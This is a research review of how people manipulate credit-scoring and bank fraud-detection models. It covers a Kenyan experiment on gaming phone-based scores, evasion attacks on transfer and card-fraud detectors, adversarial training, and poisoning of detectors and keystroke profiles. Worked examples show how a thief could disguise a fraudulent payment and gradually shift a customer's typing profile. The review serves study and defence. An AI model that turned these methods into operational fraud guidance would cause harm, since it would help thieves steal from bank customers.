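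Each week the app gave participants a "challenge". In control weeks they received a fixed payment, and in other weeks their payment depended on a single habit. One participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for each incoming call, while another might lose money for each text. The team assigned the habits and amounts at random, so it could attribute differences in behaviour to the incentives and work out how hard each habit was to change.

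The participants also had some training. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, staff talked with each participant at enrolment about ways to change different habits. The team compared this with hiring friendly hackers to look for weaknesses. The team wanted to imitate what borrowers might learn over a longer period, but the training may have made participants better at manipulation than ordinary new borrowers.

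The next table shows how many extra actions a reward of one cent per action would produce in a week, calculated from some of the estimated costs using *d* = *b* / *c* with *b* = 1.

| Habit | Estimated cost | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending texts | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving texts | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making calls | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving calls | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
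| Receiving texts from an additional person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. The exact numbers are uncertain. In a direct comparison, the estimated effect on texts sent was about 25 a week for each cent, with a standard error of 16. Some of the best predictors of income or intelligence, such as average battery level, were also easy to change.

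People differed in their ability to manipulate the measures. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier on average. When the team included differences it couldn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As in the example of Ann and Ben, such differences can change the ranking.

The team also tested whether a lender could skip the experiment and ask people how much they thought others would change their behaviour. It surveyed 171 people, mostly American online workers, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. In simulations, a score based on these guesses still resisted manipulation much better than the standard score when predicting income, but the two performed almost the same when predicting intelligence.

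### What happened when people saw the formula

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that a participant had a particular trait. The eight traits included a high income, an above-average score on an intelligence test and advanced technical skills. Some participants faced a standard formula and others a robust one, designed to account for manipulation. To keep the formulas understandable, the team used at most three habits in each.

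The standard income formula started at 301 shillings. It added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust formula added 0.542 for each call made and subtracted 0.107 for each text sent. It dropped the reward for texts received and subtracted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening. Outside the evening, the adjustment cut the penalty for sending texts, which people could easily avoid, by almost three quarters. It cut the reward for making calls by only about 13%.

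Some participants saw only the trait and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they rounded the formula's weights because focus groups had struggled with decimals.

When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when it was hidden. People who knew only that they should look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the reverse of what the formula rewarded. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, so the pattern across all the formulas is more informative than any single change.

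The team measured each formula's accuracy by comparing the payments it produced with the payments people should have received, given their actual traits. The table shows the typical error across all eight traits.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%, and showing them the robust formula raised its error by 11%. If a lender switched from a hidden standard formula to a visible robust one, the error would rise by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13.

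The robust formula's advantage when both formulas were visible is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021), but its size is uncertain. A range of two standard errors either way runs from 11% to 35% for the 23% figure and from 1% to 18% for the 9.3% figure. For income alone, the experiment showed no clear difference between the two visible formulas.

The 2020 version of the paper gave figures of 23% and about 8%, based on only three traits. The title has also become more modest since then, changing from "manipulation-proof" to "anticipate manipulation" in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), and then to "manipulation-robust".

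The choice of traits may have exaggerated the problem. The team preferred traits whose standard and robust formulas clearly differed, and it acknowledges in the appendix that this favours formulas sensitive to manipulation. A coding mistake also affected many of the robust formulas, though the team estimates that the typical one still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

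### From predicted traits to real loans

Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the experiment did not directly test repayment. The formulas were also weak predictors, because the recorded habits explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence between participants. A lender's model would normally have to predict better than this to be used.

The rewards were fairly realistic in size for Kenya, where a typical digital loan at the time was about $4.80. But participants kept their rewards, while borrowers have to repay their loans, so an honest borrower might put in less effort than the participants did. A fraudster who plans to keep the money has an incentive much closer to the participants'.

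Most lenders also use a cut-off score, whereas the experiment's payments rose gradually with the score. Applicants just below the cut-off have a strong reason to raise their scores by a few points, but those far above or below it have almost none. Manipulation might therefore affect fewer people, but they would be the applicants the lender is least sure about.

Real models can also be much harder to understand. Bal's main model combines its features in many decision trees, so the effect of one habit can depend on several others. A borrower couldn't use it as easily as a formula with three weights and a calculator. Disclosure might therefore do less damage to such a model than it did in Kenya, although applicants could still learn what to change from a simple explanation such as "you use the app irregularly".

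### Secrecy and retraining

Lenders usually respond to manipulation by keeping their models secret and retraining them from time to time. Secrecy worked well in the Kenyan experiment. The standard formula had a typical error of $3.78 when it was hidden, compared with $3.66 in control weeks, when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour.

But the participants had only a week for each challenge and little chance to learn from earlier attempts. Real borrowers can apply again, compare results with friends or look for advice online. Determined fraudsters can do much more. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a scammer who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. The scammer worked out what the lender's algorithms rewarded, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

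This case shows that keeping a credit model secret can suddenly stop protecting it. For months, the lender would have seen only a few small borrowers whose phone use looked ordinary. Secrecy may also conflict with an applicant's right to an explanation, and being open is less risky for a lender whose model is robust.

Retraining corrects a model after people have changed their behaviour, but each new version is built as if they won't change it again. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the most predictive habit was also the easiest to change. The standard method gave that habit nearly all the weight. Its average squared error rose from 0.25 before people changed their behaviour in response to the model to about 4,200 afterwards.

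The retrained model shifted the weight to other habits. Simulated borrowers then changed those habits and returned to normal on the first one, and the error was still about 1,500. On the next round, the method produced almost the same model it had started with. After 1,000 rounds, it was still alternating between two kinds of model, both bad. The robust method had an error of about 7.

The team chose these numbers to show how badly retraining can fail, and retraining did better in other simulations. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, the lender retrained on data from all earlier rounds instead of only the latest. The error fell from nearly 4,000 to about 8 after two rounds and about 4 after three, compared with 2 for the robust method. When the team used its Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust method after about four rounds, but then began to do worse.

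Four rounds could take a lender a year or more, because outcomes like those Bal predicts take three or four months to arrive. In the meantime, the lender keeps lending to people the outdated model approves.

### Signals that are cheap to change

Berg and colleagues expect people to change their behaviour if lenders widely adopt the signals they studied. They point out that some signals would be expensive to fake, such as owning the latest phone or having a paid email account. To improve others, people would have to change their habits, for example by shopping less impulsively or making fewer typing mistakes.

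That seems too optimistic about several of the ten signals. Customers who wrote their name and address only in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capital letters, and those whose email address contained their name were 30% less likely to default than others. A borrower can change either signal in a few minutes. In the Kenyan model, these signals would count as easy to manipulate and would lose much of their weight, however well they predicted default before borrowers knew about them.

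Berg and colleagues worry more about the effect on daily life. People might consider how everything they do online would look to a lender and become afraid to express their personality. Companies could react too. If lenders treated owners of a certain phone as bad risks, its maker might try to hide the model from websites.

Björkegren and colleagues measured phone use in general, so their estimates of how hard behaviour is to change don't apply directly to app event data. Opening a banking app at regular times or finishing a form takes almost no effort. But because Revolut looks at the weeks before an application, a borrower would have to start well in advance, which someone planning a fraud can do but someone who suddenly needs money can't. The long observation period may therefore discourage honest borrowers from gaming the score more than it discourages fraudsters.

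Bal's list of the method's limitations includes customers who rarely use the app, differences between countries and errors in the logs, but it does not include applicants who deliberately change their behaviour. The participants in Kenya who saw no formula often got the direction wrong, so even Bal's published list of signals, which gives no weights, could help an applicant.

### When a better score means a better borrower

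Some changes in behaviour make people more likely to repay. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which the hope of getting larger digital loans was one of the five most common reasons for saving in a mobile money account. These customers may have been trying to influence a score, but their savings could also help them repay in a bad month, whereas writing their names with capital letters would not.

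For many signals, it is hard to tell whether a borrower who changes them has become more likely to repay. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that a responsible borrower may manage their phone balance carefully, which makes their usage smoother over time. Someone who learns to do this might become better at managing money in general, or might only learn to space out their calls. Data on past borrowers can show that smooth usage and repayment go together, but not whether smoothing a borrower's usage would make them more likely to repay.

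The 2020 version of the Kenyan paper explicitly leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome, such as trying to "game" an exam by studying and learning the subject as a result. If saving is easy to increase and also makes repayment more likely, a lender using the robust method could give saving less weight and weaken a useful incentive.

A lender could test whether a phone habit makes borrowers more likely to repay by encouraging a random group of customers to adopt it and comparing their repayments with those of a similar group that wasn't encouraged. It would have to approve loans in both groups by the same rule, ignoring the new habit. Otherwise the habit would change who got a loan, and the lender couldn't tell whether it had made anyone more likely to repay.

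## Can small changes to the input data reverse a fraud or credit decision?

Small changes can reverse a decision when the model relies on inputs that the attacker can change. In a 2020 experiment with real bank transfers, more than half of an attacker's tailored frauds got past each of six detectors, although the attacker didn't know how the detectors worked. Many other published attacks are less realistic, because they alter data that a thief or borrower couldn't reach, or they produce records that couldn't exist. All of these experiments used payments or loan applications rather than typing, swiping or app event data, so they are only indirect evidence about behavioural models.

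In the Kenyan experiment, people changed their real habits. An evasion attack works backwards from the model, or from a guess at it.

### Why a bank record is not like a photograph

Much of the research on evasion concerns image classifiers, whose inputs are thousands of pixels on the same scale. A standard attack calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. The change to each pixel is too small to notice, but together the changes can alter the model's answer.

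A bank record has far fewer inputs than an image, and each has its own meaning and limits. A payment, for example, can't be negative. Software often stores a category such as card type as a row of zeros with a single 1, and a gradient attack may turn this into a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Some fields also restrict each other. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) gives the example that a loan applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

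Other inputs are calculated from past transactions, such as the total a customer has sent in the past 30 days. An attacker may calculate that a total of €1,900 would look safer than €2,400, but still has to find a payment that produces it. That payment also changes the customer's average and the number of transfers that day, so there may be no payment that gives the desired values for all three.

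The attacker also controls only part of the record. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the inputs to a card-fraud model into three groups: those the attacker can choose, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but can't change, such as the card number; and those the attacker can't see, such as the card's past transactions.

In one respect the attacker has more freedom than someone altering a photograph. Bank staff look at only a few suspicious payments, so a change doesn't have to be small or hard to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change, and conclude that the question makes little sense. They propose to measure what the change costs the attacker and what it earns:

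profit = gain from the fraud − cost of the changes.

If an attacker needs a $300 phone to disguise a payment, buying it makes no sense for a $200 payment but might for a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues found that defences treating all payments as equally important can do worse against attackers who concentrate on the valuable ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank's fraud model uses three yes-or-no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. They record whether the user pasted the account number, whether the payee is new, and whether the typing speed differs from the customer's usual speed. The model adds them up as

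log-odds = −3 + 2 × (text pasted) + 1.5 × (new payee) + 1 × (typing-speed deviation).

Log-odds are another way to express a probability, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−log-odds) converts them back. The bank blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 0.5.

| What the thief does | Log-odds | Fraud probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the number, pays a new payee, types at an unusual speed | 1.5 | 0.82 |
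| Types the number instead of pasting it | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Also types at the customer's usual speed | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Changing only the two behavioural inputs reverses the decision. The thief can't easily change the third input, because the money has to go to an account that the customer has probably never paid.

If the new-payee weight were 4, the thief's original session would have a fraud probability of 0.98 and the disguised one 0.73, so the bank would block both. But it would also block every honest customer who types normally and pays someone new, because their three inputs are identical to the disguised thief's. To tell them apart, the bank needs another input that the thief can't copy, such as the payee's record.

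### An attack on real bank transfers

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) avoids impossible records by starting with a payment. The simulated attacker proposes an ordinary transfer, calculates the inputs that a bank would derive from it, and tests them on a surrogate model. The attacker sends only the transfers that the surrogate accepts.

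The team had two sets of real transfers from one banking group. The 2012–13 set contained about 549,000 transfers by 53,000 customers, and the 2014–15 set contained about 471,000 by 58,000 customers. The data contained no known frauds, so the team worked with bank staff to add synthetic ones based on common thefts. They trained six detectors on the 2014–15 set, and each flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, about as many as a bank's staff could inspect.

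In the main test, the attacker had the older dataset and a month of the victim's transfers, which malware could collect, but knew nothing about the detector. The attacker trained a random forest on the older data as a surrogate for the detector, and could choose only the amount and time of each transfer.

| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds caught | Tailored frauds that passed, €2,500 each | Tailored frauds that passed, €15,000 each |
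|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% | 62% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100% | 98% |
| Random forest with anomaly scores and analysts' feedback | 90% | 54% | 84% |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 12% | 95% | 75% |

The random forest caught nearly all the ordinary frauds but missed most of the tailored ones. Logistic regression and Banksealer were weak even without an attack, so their results are less informative. The team had left Banksealer on the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious.

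The pass rates exclude the 29% to 42% of planned transfers that the surrogate had already rejected, so the share of the planned money that the attacker stole is a fuller measure. Against the random forest, the attacker planned to steal €4 million in transfers of €2,500 and got about €650,000, or 16%. With transfers of €15,000, the attacker got €8.1 million of a planned €24 million, or 34%.

The attacker also ran a high risk of discovery. When the attacker made up to 20 of the smaller transfers per victim, the random forest flagged at least one for 93% of victims. With up to five of the larger transfers, it flagged at least one for 68%. A bank that notices one fraudulent transfer can freeze the account and check the others.

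An attacker who also knew how the bank calculated its inputs did little better. They got 52–65% of transfers past the random forest, depending on the transfers' size, compared with 60–63% without this knowledge. Only a complete copy of the detector made a large difference. The attacker could then send only the transfers that the copy accepted, so every one passed. But against the random forest, this meant giving up more than 60% of the planned transfers.

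The team also tried attacks designed for images. The most successful one fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records fooled a random forest trained on the same data. These attacks changed the calculated totals and averages directly, which only someone inside the bank could do.

Lunghi and Molinghen's team objects that the main attack requires both a bank's old data and malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card. This objection is weaker for banking apps because criminals who take over a phone can already open the app and probably read the transfer history, though obtaining the bank's data would still be difficult. Both datasets also came from the same group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a surrogate trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank. Carminati and colleagues also suggest a different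 kind of attack, poisoning, in which undetected frauds could corrupt a detector that retrains on accepted transfers.

### Learning from declined payments

An attacker with no dataset can try payments and see which ones the bank declines. FRAUD-RLA, a program that Lunghi and colleagues built in 2025, does this by reinforcement learning. It chooses values for the inputs it controls, receives a reward if the payment passes, and gradually shifts towards choices that have worked.

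In tests on simulated card payments, the program attacked a random forest. When it could set every input, its average success rate was 15% over the first 300 attempts and 75% over the first 4,000. When it couldn't control the inputs based on the card's and the merchant terminal's history, the rates were 24% and 28%. Over 4,000 attempts, the random forest was much safer when it used inputs that the attacker couldn't set.

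Even without control of the history inputs, the program still had a success rate against a neural network of about 79% over the first 300 attempts and 97% over 4,000. The two models had caught 82% and 81% of frauds in ordinary testing, so a bank that compared only those figures would not have noticed the difference in how well they resisted attack.

In this simulation, the bank blocks the card as well as the payment when an attack fails, so a 15% success rate over 300 attempts means about 255 blocked cards. Real attackers would also learn more slowly. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), written with an employee of the payments company Worldline, points out that investigators may block a card some time after the software has accepted a payment. An accepted payment is therefore uncertain evidence that the method works, and the bank may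 have updated its model before the attacker finds out.

### Attacks that produce valid records

Researchers sometimes generate altered records without any restrictions and then discard the impossible ones. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) compared this method with attacks that keep the records possible at every step, and showed that discarding impossible records afterwards can make a model look much safer than it is.

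For example, a loan's monthly instalment depends on the amount *A*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *A* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / [(1 + *r*)^*t* − 1].

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack reduces the loan to $9,500, the instalment has to fall to about $316. An unrestricted attack may change one figure without the other, and a simple check would then reject the record before it reached the model. Zeng and colleagues recalculate the instalment after each step of the attack, so the two figures always agree.

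The most realistic version of the attack is also limited to fields the attacker controls. A borrower can choose the loan amount and report an income, for example, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

The main test used a neural network whose internal workings the attacker knew. The table shows how many decisions the attack reversed with valid records, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced, and only fields the attacker can change |
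|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

For loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, discarding invalid records afterwards left almost none, while the realistic attack reversed more than 2,800 decisions. That is roughly one in ten if the attack covered the whole test set of about 27,000 loans. Limiting the attack to the borrower's own fields produced more valid records, probably because the other fields stayed consistent with each other.

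For online card payments, the same limit reduced the number of reversed decisions from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the fraud model relied mostly on inputs the attacker couldn't change, like the model in the worked example that gave a heavy weight to new payees. A fourth dataset contained real card payments with anonymised columns. It had no meaningful rules to enforce, and the attack reversed no decisions.

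These counts don't translate directly into losses. They include changes in either direction, so some of the reversed loan decisions may be good loans that the model came to reject, which no applicant would want. The attack could also move each input by only 0.1 on a standardised scale. For a number such as income, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. It is too little to turn a yes-or-no input from 1 to 0, so the attack apparently couldn't switch categories, though a real borrower can do so by choosing a different loan purpose. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit as a stress test and say future work should use the attacker's costs, as Kireev and colleagues proposed.

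The test that enforced the rules also covered only the neural network, whereas many banks use models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost. The team tried a different attack on XGBoost that needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings, but discarded invalid records only after the attack. The results therefore don't show how well XGBoost would resist an attacker who follows the rules from the start.

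Another possible danger is a single change that works on many records. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes a way to find such changes while obeying rules learned from the data, and tests it on loan processing and other tasks. Criminals could reuse or sell such a change without studying each application.

### Altered loan applications

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (December 2025), Baviskar tested a small neural network on one set of loan records. The attacker knew everything about the model and could move each changeable input by up to 0.05 standard deviations. If incomes had a standard deviation of $60,000, that would be $3,000. An attack using projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced the model's Gini coefficient from 47% to 31.5% and its accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%.

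The attack respected limits on individual inputs, such as a minimum age, but not rules that connect several inputs. It also made predictions worse for good and bad borrowers alike, while real applicants only want to look better. Baviskar reports that the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%. That figure appears to be based on the model's own default probabilities, in which case it measures a change in the lender's forecast rather than in actual losses.

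A larger study from September 2026, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* by Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three types of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. The researchers let attacks change only what they considered to be under the applicant's control. The gradient attacks could alter annual income, debt relative to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of the credit limit in use.

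This is more realistic than letting an attack change everything, but the altered applications could still be inconsistent. For example, an attack could raise income without lowering the debt-to-income ratio to match. A lender can also check card balances with a credit bureau. The changes may also have been large, since each input could move by a tenth of its range, and incomes ran up to $8.7 million before the team removed implausible values.

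The attacks did moderate damage. The one-step FGSM attack reduced the share of defaulting loans that the transformer detected from 76% to 66%. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that will reverse a decision, reduced it to 51%.

Without an attack, the models had a Gini of about 81%. That is surprisingly high for new loans, since a participant in the Kenyan study of credit scoring considered 30% decent. Some field in this dataset may reveal more about the outcome than a lender would normally know. On loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, the Gini was only about 40%, which is more typical, and the attacks did more harm. FGSM reduced the neural network's Gini from 40% to 18%, and DeepFool to 9%.

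### Training a model on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. Developers generate altered records, label them with the true outcome and add them to the training data, so the model learns to give the right answer despite the changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues used altered loans for 20% of each training set, then tested every defence against every attack. The table gives the transformer's Gini on the Lending Club data. "Random extremes" is a cruder attack that pushes some inputs to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories without using the model.

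| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 81% | 74% | 71% | 73% |
| FGSM | 80% | 96% | 79% | 72% |
| DeepFool | 81% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| Random extremes | 81% | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| A mixture | 81% | 96% | 83% | 75% |

Training on attacks helped most when the test attack resembled the training attack. A model trained on FGSM did extremely well against FGSM and against PGD, which works in a similar way. But it did no better than the ordinary model against random extremes, and training on random extremes gave no protection against FGSM. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection, although the mixture can include only attacks the developers have thought of. The general pattern was the same in the Prosper data.

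The 96% looks too good, because the model ranked borrowers better under attack than without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the inputs by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. Each model's accuracy on repaid loans was the same with and without FGSM, so the team seems to have altered only the loans that defaulted. This may also explain the result, because any sign of tampering would then identify a bad borrower. Real borrowers who repay also exaggerate their incomes, so the same sign would be less informative to a lender.

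DeepFool is probably a better guide because it makes the smallest change it can, which leaves less of a pattern to recognise. Training the transformer on DeepFool examples raised its Gini under that attack from 71% to 81%, about the same as its Gini with no attack.

Defences had mixed results in other studies. In FraudBench, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets with meaningful rules. Cutting off values more than three standard deviations from the average did not help on the Lending Club loans and made matters worse on the two sets of card payments. This defence was unlikely to help, since the attack moved numbers by only a tenth of a standard deviation. In Baviskar's study, adversarial training raised the Gini under attack from 31.5% to only about 33%, recovering about a ninth of the loss, though Baviskar describes the recovery in performance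 as substantial. The predicted probabilities improved more, with their average gap from the actual default rates falling from about 8 percentage points under attack to 3.

In their 2023 paper with Worldline, Lunghi and colleagues called adversarial training a "highly incomplete defense" and warned that it can make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking. The lending study found little such loss of accuracy. Even so, lenders have good reason, based on the results in its table, to distrust any claim of robustness based on testing against a single attack.

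### What applies to typing, swiping and app use

Models are vulnerable when they rely on inputs that the attacker can change, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to behavioural data. The person using the app influences nearly all of the behavioural data from a session, including the typing, the swipes and the route through the app. A fraud model based on these alone would probably be more like the Lending Club model, where the attack worked well, than the card-payment model, where it mostly failed. Adding inputs that the attacker can't change, such as the payee's history, should help.

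A stored profile gives some protection because the thief can't see it. In the worked example, the thief has to know the customer's usual typing speed to remove the deviation. A common speed will match many customers, but matching the others takes recordings or repeated attempts. Similarly, the attacker in the bank experiment needed the transaction history to predict the detector's inputs.

Altered behavioural data must also form valid records. A swipe's average speed is its length divided by its duration, so an attack that changes all three separately may produce values that no real swipe could have. Some of the behavioural experiments described earlier fed calculated values directly into the model. FraudBench suggests that discarding impossible swipes afterwards would not be enough, because an attacker could produce valid ones from the start.

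The main obstacle to manipulating a credit model based on app event data is the history it uses, since a borrower can't alter weeks of logs on the day of the application. To avoid changing any real habits, the borrower would have to send the lender false events throughout those weeks.

Success rates for attacks that change payment details don't apply to attacks that imitate typing, because a thief can enter any amount into a payment form but needs practice or software on the device to produce a particular rhythm. The mathematical limits on the size of a change also suit behavioural data poorly. If the gap between two keystrokes has a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, a limit of a tenth of that allows a change of 3 milliseconds, which a clock that moves in steps of 16 milliseconds would usually miss. A criminal has no reason to stay within such a limit, since people's typing varies far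 more than this from day to day.

Surrogate attacks may work better or worse on behavioural data than on bank records. The altered mouse paths in the study by Tan and colleagues carried over between different types of model more often than the image-style attacks on bank records did. But the data, models and methods all differed, so neither result can reliably predict how well such attacks would work against a bank's typing or swiping model.

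Adversarial training would probably have the same weakness with behavioural data as with loan data. For example, a model trained on the random pauses of the Herodotus malware might not detect a different pattern of pauses.

A more direct test would run altered taps and keystrokes through the bank's own software that calculates the model's inputs, then count the fraudulent payments that passed and add up their value. Carminati and colleagues came close to this with bank transfers, but there seems to be no published equivalent for behavioural biometrics.

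## Can attackers corrupt what a model learns?

In experiments, attackers have corrupted both the fraud models that banks use across many customers and the stored profiles of individual customers. In one simulation, thieves who knew little about a bank's fraud model stole up to €388,000 from 30 customers in two months, while the model kept retraining on the thefts it had missed. In another, slow changes to typing samples sharply raised the error rates of typing checks. No public report seems to describe such an attack on a bank's live behavioural system.

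These attacks, known as poisoning, change what a model or profile learns. After launch, a bank periodically retrains the shared model that scores all its customers, using past cases labelled as fraud or genuine. It also updates each customer's stored profile, often automatically, after sessions it accepts. One thief supplies only a tiny part of the shared model's training data, but can noticeably change one customer's profile in a few sessions.

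### Frauds that the bank files as genuine

A bank labels a payment as fraud if its staff confirm an alert or the customer complains, and usually treats the rest as genuine. A fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data with the wrong label. When the bank retrains the model on this data, the model may become more likely to classify similar frauds as genuine.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who exploits this. The Politecnico di Milano team included some of the researchers behind the evasion attack on real bank transfers described earlier. They used similar data from an Italian bank, again with synthetic frauds added.

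As in that attack, the thief can see the victims' past transfers and trains a surrogate model on older data from the same bank. The thief chooses the number, size and timing of the new transfers but can't choose the labels. In the hardest version, the thief doesn't know the detector's inputs, type, training data or retraining schedule.

If the surrogate rejects a proposed transfer, the thief lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the amount is too small to be worthwhile. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten proposed transfers. The thief sends the rest to the bank. If the bank's detector flags a transfer, the bank freezes that victim's account. Otherwise, the bank adds the transfer to its training data as genuine and retrains the detector a week or two later. The thief then returns with larger and more frequent transfers.

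The team attacked six detectors, with 30 victims each time, using cautious, medium and greedy versions of the thief. The table shows the amount stolen over two months, averaged across the three versions, when the bank retrained the detector every two weeks.

| Detector | Thief knows nothing about it | Same thief, with the team's defence | Thief knows everything | Same thief, with the team's defence |
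|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with anomaly scores and analysts' feedback | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

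A greedy thief who knew everything about the support vector machine stole the most, €1,029,231. Knowing only the detector's inputs and retraining schedule gave no consistent advantage. The detector eventually caught thieves without complete knowledge in 53% to 91% of their victims' accounts, but often only after several thefts.

The two detectors that lost least also raised the most false alarms, flagging 9% and 7% of genuine transfers, compared with 4–5% for the others. Even 4% is far more than the 1% of transfers that the detectors in the earlier experiment could flag, so a bank with few investigators might have to set a threshold that flags fewer transfers and lose more.

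It is unclear how much of the loss came from poisoning the shared model. The accepted frauds made up only about 0.01–0.02% of all transfers when the thief had limited knowledge, and Paladini and colleagues report no comparison with a detector that never retrained. The detectors also compare each payment with the victim's own recent payments, so each accepted fraud makes the next large transfer look less unusual, even before the bank retrains the detectors.

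The simulation also assumes that no victim complains. The thief with no knowledge of the detector took almost €10,000 per victim on average when the detector was a support vector machine. Many customers would notice a loss that large within two months, and their complaints would stop the thefts and correct the labels.

### Training on imitation frauds

The team's defence is a form of adversarial training. The bank takes genuine transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and changes details that a thief can't easily match, such as the payee's account and the internet connection. If the current model accepts one of these artificial frauds, the bank labels it as fraud, replaces the original transfer in the training data with it, and retrains the model.

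Against the thief with no knowledge of the detector, this reduced the average loss by 6% to 99%, depending on the detector. It worked best with XGBoost and worst with the system that used analysts' feedback. In one test of that system, the loss rose by 32%, from about €47,000 to €61,000. Against the thief with complete knowledge, the average reduction was between 24% and 76%.

The defence works mainly by catching the first theft. If that theft succeeds, the model may still learn from it and accept larger ones. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. A detector that flags 5% of genuine transfers would then flag between 5.7% and 9.1%.

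General methods for finding poisoned data helped little. Anomaly detectors flag training examples that differ from the rest, but the thief had designed these transfers to resemble the victim's normal payments.

### When the attacker controls the labels

Someone who can alter the bank's records of which cases were fraud could do more damage. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an experiment on insurance claims in which poisoning cut the share of frauds a model caught from 88% to 47%. The attack included flipping labels at random, according to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance.

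The thief in the Milan study couldn't do this. It would probably take an insider or a break-in at the bank or one of its data suppliers. Customers can also affect some labels, since falsely disputing a genuine payment may cause the bank to record it as fraud. But a few false disputes are much less harmful than widespread changes to the records.

### Moving one customer's profile

An intruder can change a stored profile without touching the bank's records. Suppose that a profile holds only the customer's average gap between keys, which is 200 milliseconds (ms). The bank accepts any session within 30 ms of that average, then moves the average a tenth of the way towards the new session:

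new average = old average + (session − old average) / 10.

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012) uses an update rule of this form. An intruder with a natural gap of 260 ms would fail the check, but could type faster, with a gap of 230 ms. The bank would accept the session and move the average by 30 / 10 = 3 ms. Next time, the intruder could use a gap of 233 ms.

| Intruder's session | Gap typed | Profile average afterwards | Slowest gap now accepted |
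|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 ms | 203 ms | 233 ms |
| 2 | 233 ms | 206 ms | 236 ms |
| 5 | 242 ms | 215 ms | 245 ms |
| 10 | 257 ms | 230 ms | 260 ms |

After ten sessions, the intruder can type naturally. The customer's usual 200 ms is now at the opposite edge of the accepted range, and one more session from the intruder would lock the customer out. The customer might then complain and expose the attack.

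The calculation assumes the customer stays away. If the customer logs in at 200 ms after each intrusion, each login moves the average back towards 200 ms. After ten rounds the average is about 218 ms, and it never quite reaches 230 ms however long the intruder continues. An account that its owner rarely uses is therefore easier to corrupt.

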